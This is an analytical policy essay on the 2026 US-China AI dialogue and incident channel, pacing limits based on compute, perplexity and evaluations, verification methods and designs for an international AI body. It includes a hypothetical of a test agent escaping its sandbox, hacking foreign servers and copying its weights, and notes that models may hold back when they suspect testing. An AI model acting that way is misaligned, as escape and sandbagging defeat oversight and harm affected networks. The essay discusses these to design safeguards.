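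Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. On 24 September, the day of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi was more forthcoming at the White House that morning. He proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue, work together against misuse and keep the technology under human control, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026).

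### Two versions of the September agreement

The governments did not issue a joint text. The American version appears in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI. In substance, both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, another exchange in the autumn, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

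The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and reported that both leaders had agreed to use this term instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An official who wanted to avoid sending an alert could therefore argue that an ordinary model was not an "SI" system. A shared definition of an incident would remove this problem, whichever name the governments preferred.

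The dates differ slightly too. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese promised it "in November 2026". Sputnik translated the American phrase into Chinese as "before November", which would have required the governments to meet by the end of October. The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two countries' armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although an AI incident involving military computers could require both.

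Officials soon described the agreement in ways that suited their own governments. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Three days after the summit ended in Washington, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to keep talking through the dialogue, and in the same answer called for a global system of AI governance with the UN at its centre (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). The two governments could still run an alert line, since they don't have to agree on the UN's role to send each other warnings.

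### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Reports of the result varied widely. The fullest official account is the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, by 杨 and 王 (2026), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua.

| Reported outcome | Who reported it | Does it appear in the Chinese readout? |
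|---|---|---|
| The two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xinhua | Yes, as Xi's position |
| The two countries should cooperate more on "super intelligence" | Xinhua | Yes, as Trump's position |
| The governments will write an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability" | Xinhua | Yes, as an agreement, but with no mention of AI |
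| Global regulation could hamper innovation | Euronews | No |
| People should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television | No |
| The two countries will set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety | BigGo Finance | No |

Xinhua's readout used the Chinese term for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and the term for "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. Neither man is recorded as mentioning the incident channel.

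*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions, which are consistent with what both had said before. However, Xi's position commits China to little, because a call for coordination does not oblige any Chinese developer to accept a test or disclose an accident. Trump also supports cooperation in general terms.

A day later, on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If so, they went well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the scope is unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and then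 that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires on an incoming missile without waiting for an operator would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The evidence for the "minimum guardrails" is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase but does not list any guardrails. It also reports that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Until one of the governments publishes the guardrails, the safest description of the Shenzhen summit is that both leaders spoke in favour of cooperation, and that an American minister afterwards reported an oral understanding on military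 AI that China has not publicly set out.

It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and that the Americans expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government is known to have announced a separate session, a list of participants or a result. They may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

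The start date of the dialogue is similarly unclear. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue, and the phrase "next exchange" in both September texts supports this. But when a Bloomberg journalist asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be, the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge, without naming it, and did not say that the meeting had already happened (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

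### What a working channel needs

Two governments that want to warn each other reliably of an incident must agree in advance on what to report, how soon, who will answer, how to recognise a genuine message, what the recipient may do with it, and what should happen next. Agreeing on these points is harder than setting up a telephone line, but states have settled most of them for nuclear accidents.

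A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no one abroad, and on 28 April workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Within five months states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which now binds both the United States and China.

| Element | Convention after Chernobyl | What is public about the US–China AI channel |
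|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect safety in another state | No agreed definition; the United States had proposed incidents that count as "national security events" |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with details to follow promptly | None; Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings |
| Staff | Each state names a contact point that is available at all times | Nothing |
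| Authentication | Left to the working procedures of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nothing |
| Use of the information | Unrestricted, unless the sender gives it in confidence | Nothing |
| Response | The sender answers follow-up questions as far as it reasonably can; a companion treaty covers requests for help | Nothing |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

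Some of this may exist in private. The authentication procedure should stay private, because publishing it would help an impostor. There is much less reason to keep the definition and the deadline secret, because companies need to know which events their government expects them to report.

The hardest part is defining an incident. If the definition covers every intrusion by an AI agent, serious warnings could be lost among hundreds of minor ones. If it covers only proven threats to national security, the alert will arrive after weeks of investigation. One solution is to define an incident by facts that a developer can establish within hours, without judging intent or estimating damage. For example, a government might have to send an alert when an AI system has entered computers without permission, some of those computers are or may be in the other country, and the developer cannot confirm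 that it has stopped the system.

Authentication matters more for warnings about AI than it did for warnings about reactors, because AI can imitate an official's voice and writing, and a forged alert could start the crisis that the channel is meant to prevent. The channel should also work without the public internet or any computers that an escaped AI agent might have entered.

Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was actually a pair of teleprinter links. Its designers preferred written messages because they gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding. Operators tested the line every hour, and each government delivered the keys for its coded messages through its embassy in the other's capital. The hotline had no list of reportable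 events, since leaders would decide when to use it. In 1971 the two governments added a duty to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war.

An AI channel needs to connect both technical specialists and senior leaders. After a technical accident, specialists need to exchange computer addresses at any hour without waiting for a president. If the other side has already mistaken the accident for an attack, only senior leaders can calm the situation.

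The record between Washington and Beijing gives some reason to doubt the second kind. The two presidents have had a direct line since 1998, but after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone senior in Beijing to take their calls. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China has tended to withhold contact during a crisis when it is angry, and a warning system depends on people answering then.

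### An escaped agent, step by step

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased agent on a Friday night. The agent finds a flaw in its test environment, reaches the internet and looks for more computing power to finish its task. It breaks into rented servers in Singapore and from there into the network of a company that runs container terminals in southern China.

The developer's security staff might find out first, if they are watching the agent's network traffic. Otherwise, it will probably be the terminal company, which sees a fast and skilful intrusion from Singapore with no ransom demand. Chinese investigators could reasonably suspect American intelligence, particularly if the two countries are in a dispute over Taiwan that week. Bessent has said that the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and an early message could prevent one of this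 kind.

The American government cannot warn China of an incident it does not know about, and it may be the last to find out. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so a company that discovered the escape on Friday could lawfully wait more than two weeks. The report would then go to a Californian agency, not to the officials who staff the line to Beijing. California's definition also mostly covers incidents involving injury, death or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt no one might not count. New York's 72-hour limit is better but still slow when an agent is active in a foreign port.

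Before sending a useful alert, American officials would need the developer to tell them:

- when the agent got out, and whether it is still running
- whether it copied its own weights to another machine
- which computers it entered, and which passwords or keys it holds
- what it was trying to do, and how capable it is at hacking
- how network staff can recognise and block it

They could send only the first and third of these in the initial message, and the rest as they learned it. The convention on nuclear accidents works this way, with a brief notification first and details afterwards.

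The company has several reasons to stay silent. It may not be sure what happened, and its lawyers will want to establish the facts before anyone puts them in writing. An admission could bring lawsuits, lost customers and official inquiries like those the European Commission was considering over the summer's incidents. It could also reveal to competitors the abilities of a model they don't know exists.

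The US government has its own reasons not to warn China. A warning would reveal to a rival how capable the unreleased model is and which flaws it used, some of which American intelligence agencies might want to keep for themselves. China could publish the admission or use it to justify retaliation. Officials might decide to have the developer shut the agent down quietly and hope that the terminal company never works out where it came from.

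The temptation to stay silent is stronger with AI than with radiation. Monitoring stations abroad will eventually detect a large radioactive release, and weather records help to trace it. Even so, when stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in autumn 2017, no state sent a notification. Scientists traced the cloud most probably to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. An intrusion by an AI agent can look like thousands of other cyberattacks and may never be traced to a laboratory, so a government that stays silent is less likely to be found out.

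The Chinese side also has to decide whether to believe the message. A government whose spies had been caught would also say "It was an accident." The alert becomes more credible if it includes details that help the victim remove the agent, since a spy agency would seldom give up its access. The two governments could agree beforehand that the sender will provide such details and that the recipient will not retaliate for a fixed period while its experts check them. If the recipient also promised not to publish the alert or search the reported flaws for ways to attack others, the sender would have less to lose, although neither could easily verify that promise.

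The channel would work less well if the agent ran on an open-weight model, as many Chinese models are. The person who downloaded the model could be anywhere, and its developer and the Chinese government might not know about the incident. Bessent has described warnings about incidents involving each side's own models, which seems to assume that developers can see what their models are doing.

### A first step that restrains no developer

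The objection is that an alert comes after something has gone wrong. The agreement does not require a developer to test a model, delay a release or make a test environment more secure. Trump said on the morning of the Washington talks that he wanted no change, and there is no evidence that any developer has acted differently because of what followed. The channel could make restraint less likely if the two governments present it as proof that they have dealt with the danger.

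Supporters can reply that no stronger arrangement was available. A president who rejects global rules agreed to this one within a week of Bessent's proposal, and it does not depend on either country trusting the other's companies. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw its working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who have exchanged routine messages for a year will find it easier to discuss something difficult.

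Cold War history supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after they agreed on the hotline, and they agreed to limits on missiles in 1972. But the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, while the hotline was in operation. The hotline reduced the danger of a misunderstanding but had no evident effect on the number of weapons.

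An AI channel could do slightly more than that, because it would expose how much each government depends on companies for information. The Soviet and American governments owned their missiles and knew when one was missing, but in AI the companies hold the information, so a government that promises prompt warnings has to make its developers report to it promptly. A federal rule requiring American companies to report within hours might also lead them to monitor their tests more closely, since they cannot report an escape they have not noticed. The incident reporting that Andy Burnham wants in a Manchester Compact would serve the same purpose. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced such a rule in connection with the channel.

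On balance the agreement is worth having, mainly because a mistaken belief about who launched a cyberattack could be far more dangerous than the intrusion itself. So far the two governments have only decided to build a channel, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it. They could show progress with little effort by publishing a definition and announcing a successful test of the channel. Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami.

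## Setting a limit that outsiders can verify

A limit on development would restrict which models developers can build, which even a perfect incident channel would not do. By the autumn of 2026, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed "pacing", which means controlling the speed of development without necessarily stopping it. But Leicht (2026) pointed out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant in practice, and warned that policymakers would adopt a flawed version if no one worked out the details.

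A limit has to specify what is measured, what level is allowed, when it is measured, who measures it and what happens if the limit is exceeded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the most prominent proposal so far on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The table compares their proposal with an invented limit that specifies all five parts.

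| Part | A complete limit (invented) | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Computation used in training | Perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with other measurements |
| Level | 10^25 operations | Not stated |
| Moment | Before training begins, and again when it ends | Before a developer passes each limit |
| Measurer | An inspector whom the developer does not choose | Not stated |
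| Consequence | The developer stops until the inspector approves its safeguards, and pays a fine if it does not | The developer waits until it can show adequate safeguards, with no stated penalty |

The gaps, which *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also notes, are understandable in a first proposal. But unless an outside party does the measuring and exceeding the limit has a consequence, a shared limit would work much like the thresholds companies already set for themselves.

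### Training computation

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

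Legislators already use training compute as a threshold. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 poses a systemic risk. Crossing either threshold brings extra duties but is not prohibited. Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, the model's behaviour cannot distort it, and it requires physical chips that outsiders can count.

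Its weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The next table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. It assumes that training lasts 90 days, and that each Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

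| | Operations needed | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |

A developer needs a large, conspicuous data centre for the first of these runs but could do the last on one floor of an ordinary building.

Anthropic has since provided evidence that the erosion is well advanced. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could therefore miss capable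 models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June. At a sixfold annual improvement, that tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. A regulator would have to cut the threshold sixfold every year to keep it at the same level of capability.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. A commenter replied that McCandlish had referred only to "most" of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The concern still stands, because a rule needs to cover every dangerous model, not just the largest.

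### Perplexity

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a text. The loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, which is equivalent to guessing among 2.8 equally likely options. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would be a minimum.

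Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. He published the average loss of thirteen OpenAI models on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

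Such a level may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The acceleration may partly reflect how OpenAI measured loss, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this possible but unlikely. He notes that the company admits its test sample is small.

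Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets out the objections with Anthropic's figures.

The most serious problem with limiting loss is that it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is considerably more capable.

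Kaplan also objected that developers can shift a model's perplexity by changing how they train it or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z. The model would pass any limit but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but could find it harder to judge a new training objective that happens to raise perplexity.

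The last objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Anthropic also warned that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an "overhang". A rival could steal it, or a developer could apply it all at once when the parties relaxed the limit.

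Comparing companies is also difficult, but this problem can probably be solved. Companies use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the average losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set, though it would have to keep the text secret so that no one could train on it.

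They conclude that a perplexity limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, although they prefer other ways of slowing development. That seems right. o3 shows that perplexity can't be the only limit, but both companies already favour more than one measure. Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity, which is a precise but incomplete measure.

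### Capability evaluations

Governments worry about what a model can help someone do, and evaluations come closest to measuring this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model. If 10 of 50 succeeded without the model and 25 of 50 with it, the model would have raised the success rate from 20 to 50 percent, an effect that neither training computation nor perplexity can show.

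Evaluations can come too late, though. A developer knows before training how much computation it plans to use, and it can track the loss during pretraining, but it can measure many abilities only once the model is trained. By then it may already have built a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Testing at intervals during training helps, as does setting the limit some way below the dangerous level. Trials with human novices are also slow, and a developer may produce a new version of a model every few weeks.

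Scores are also easy to understate. Developers normally want a model to do well, but under a capability limit a low score lets them continue. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* contains separate forecasts for "low elicitation" and "high elicitation" on three benchmarks, because results depend on how much effort testers put into the prompts, tools and software around a model. A developer could report the lower figure without lying. It could also test an early version, or publish only the results that suited it.

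A model that suspects it is being tested could hold back and appear to be within a limit that it actually exceeds. GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected it was being tested when the British institute examined it. Fine-tuning can sometimes reveal hidden abilities, so a credible limit would require outside evaluators to fine-tune the model and choose the tests.

A combined index would be harder to manipulate than any single test, but it is imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If governments had set a limit at 162, no one could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the interval covers more than five months of progress.

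The measures work better together than separately. A compute threshold could determine which developers outsiders examine, and it should be low enough to allow for better training methods. Perplexity could give an early warning during training, and evaluation results would then determine whether the developer may continue. A company that hid an ability from the evaluations might still have to explain an unusually low perplexity, and one that shifted its effort to reinforcement learning would still face the evaluations.

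### Checking that the figures are true

A developer can misreport any of these quantities, so a limit also needs verification. The main methods differ in what they can detect, how much they expose and whether they exist yet.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations by developers | Gaps and contradictions, once there is other evidence to compare | The scale and timing of training | Partly in force: developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 operations |
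| Chip registry | Chips that have gone missing or changed hands | Who owns how much computing power | Proposed internationally; export licences and customs records give a partial count |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips at a known site, and work that does not match the declaration | Customers' data, training methods and possibly model weights | Proposed; no international inspections of AI data centres |
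| Power and satellite monitoring | The existence and approximate size of large sites | Little that a foreign government could not already see | In use by researchers and presumably by intelligence agencies |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location or, in stronger designs, what it has computed | Location and activity, and possibly new flaws for hackers | Basic security and location features exist; records that could withstand a hostile state do not |
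| Interviews with staff | Secret projects, and new methods that leave no physical trace | Trade secrets, and the employees themselves | Proposed for AI; weapons inspectors have long used them |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment, including rigged tests | Whatever the employee knows | Legal protection in California and the EU; no international channel |

Satellites can photograph the substation and rows of cooling equipment that a 45-megawatt site needs, but the photographs do not show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. The 1.3-megawatt site in the earlier example draws about as much power as a thousand American homes, and a satellite would probably miss it.

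The technical report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of trying to find secret data centres. Chips are easier to follow because a registry could begin at the factories of TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, and record every later sale. Registering the chips already in use would be harder. Even the low end of Epoch's estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than 300 times the 900 in the example.

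Inspections work well at sites that inspectors know about. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 900 of them for a prohibited run. If inspectors check the activity logs of 500 chips at random, they have about a 99 percent chance of finding the run, assuming that any log from it would reveal it and that the operator has not falsified the logs. They have no chance if the same 900 chips are in an unregistered warehouse.

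Counting training operations does not show which model they produced, and a developer might give evaluators a weaker model than its best. One proposal is for the training computers to record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights at intervals. Inspectors could repeat a short stretch of training from one saved version to check that it leads to the next, then confirm that the model under evaluation has the final fingerprint. They could do this on the developer's own machines, without any copy of the weights leaving the building.

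*Mechanisms built into chips.* A chip can help show where it is by answering signals from computers at known locations. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, its delay limits how far away the chip can be. Nvidia developed optional location software of this kind in 2025. More ambitious designs would keep a signed record of a chip's work, or stop the chip when a licence expired. However, the owner physically holds the chip, and a government determined to cheat could spend years learning to defeat the mechanism.

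The same technical report discusses limits on the connections between chips. Large pretraining runs need thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, so hardware that allowed fast connections only within small groups could run models for customers but would be poor at pretraining. This would restrict reinforcement learning less, because chips spend much of that stage generating a model's attempts at tasks and need to exchange less data. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, training also becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

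Staff can reveal things that no hardware check will find, such as a new training method or a decision to make a model fail a test. An interview is useful only if the employee can speak freely, which is difficult when a company lawyer or government official is in the room. California protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and the EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting tool. An employee who told a foreign government about a breach would have no such protection and could be prosecuted for revealing trade secrets or for espionage.

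Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains the closest thing to a plan for continuous inspection. The company intends to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents, and monitor measures such as the share of research that AI performs. The White House accord of September covers outside audits, internal controls and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Neither arrangement covers a Chinese developer. Resident evaluators could answer many of the questions that satellite monitoring leaves open, but only at companies that invite them.

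Better AI may weaken the verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that making them withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult. Such AI could, for instance, find flaws in a chip's security or fabricate consistent records. Some of the methods also need years of research before anyone could rely on them.

Declarations, satellite monitoring and resident evaluators could support a limited agreement now, and a registry of new chips requires cooperation from only a few manufacturers and governments. Tamper-resistant chips would take longer, since engineers must design them and customers must replace the chips they already own. That delay matters because efficiency gains keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs. If the new chips took three years to put in place and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model that needs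 32,000 H100s today would need about 150 by then.

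## Designing a standing body

A limit on frontier models needs people to keep a chip registry, send in evaluators and decide what the results mean, year after year. Summits are badly suited to this work because the host and agenda change each time. In the best-known proposal for a permanent body, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called in spring 2023 for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and António Guterres soon backed the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recounts these events, predicts several overlapping institutions that each handle part of the problem, rather than a single body.

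In LawAI's *International AI Institutions* (2023), Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new institutions and sorted them into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and sharing of benefits. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues grouped eight functions into four bodies: one to assess the science, one to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to widen access to AI, and one to do safety research. The two schemes largely agree, but Ho and colleagues include no body for emergency response. That omission looks more serious since AI agents broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026.

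### The decisions a designer has to take

| Decision | One choice, and the case for it | Another choice, and the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Set standards and share information: states join easily because they give up little | Inspect and enforce too: the rules still work when a developer would rather ignore them |
| Membership | A few states with developers or chip factories: they can agree quickly | All states: more legitimacy and fewer havens |
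| Voting | Consensus: powerful states join because nobody can outvote them | Majority or weighted votes: one state cannot block action |
| Who tests | Home-state regulators: secrets stay in the country | International staff: the tester has no national champion to protect |
| Who sees results | The body and the home state: developers disclose more | All members or the public: bad results are hard to bury |
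| Trigger for action | A fixed score or amount of computation: fast and hard to lobby against | A board's judgement: it can respond to dangers the test missed |
| Sanction | Publicity or a lost certificate: cheap enough to use | Loss of chips or markets, or force: it might deter a determined state |
| Funding | Contributions from states: independent of industry | Fees from developers: income grows with the work |
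| Staff | Permanent employees: their loyalty is to the body | Experts on loan: their skills are up to date |
| Secrets | Hold very little: there is little to steal | Hold detailed data under strict rules: the body can check claims itself |

These choices affect one another. A body that votes by consensus will seldom use severe sanctions against a member. If national regulators do the testing and the whole world sees the results, each regulator has a reason to test leniently. A fixed trigger also needs a fixed test procedure, as the Network's pilot exercise showed.

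Voting rules are probably the hardest choice, because the states that most need to be bound can also refuse to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) lists three ways to give powerful states more influence: weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus. The IAEA's board uses a version of permanent seats. It reserves places for the ten states that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology, so the membership can change as countries develop. An AI body could copy this rule, but after the United States and China it would have to fill eight seats with states that are far behind.

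Governments can gain influence over a standing body by funding it. The United States has traditionally paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and an agency that depends on one government for that much will be reluctant to offend it. Charging developers fees instead would avoid this, but would make the body reluctant to offend those companies.

The IAEA offers a useful precedent for handling secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a hidden Iraqi weapons programme, the agency began to accept intelligence from member states. To reassure those states, it restricted the material to a few staff members, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished leaks. A government could also brief the director general privately. Trager and colleagues think similar rules would help an AI body but would not persuade frontier states to share everything. For instance, a state that knew of a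 new training method that cuts the necessary computation tenfold could recommend a lower compute threshold without explaining why, but other members would have to trust it.

### A network of national institutes

The easiest standing body to create would have each country's institute test the models it can access and share what it learns. It would need no treaty, and commercial secrets would stay with governments that the developers already deal with. The existing Network works roughly this way. It has improved test methods but is not known to have changed a model's release.

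A stronger version could oblige each institute to tell the others within, say, 72 hours when a model crosses a threshold. But the arrangement would still depend on the home state's goodwill. In 2026, British testers lost access to new American models for 17 days because of a request from the White House. A network also has nobody to settle disagreements between institutes about whether a model is too dangerous.

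### Certifying countries, as in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, leaves airline licensing to national authorities, but audits them and publishes how far each one meets its standards. It has no power to punish, but other countries can penalise states that fall short. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it decides that the country's oversight does not meet ICAO standards. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same standards. ICAO also helps the states that fail. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

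Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. To be certified, a country would have to license frontier models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its firms directly.

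The cleverest part of the plan is its enforcement. Sanctions usually fail because each state hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this plan, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified, so the penalty would apply by default and states would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that this arrangement could collapse if a large market left. The plan also protects secrets fairly well, because only the home regulator inspects a developer.

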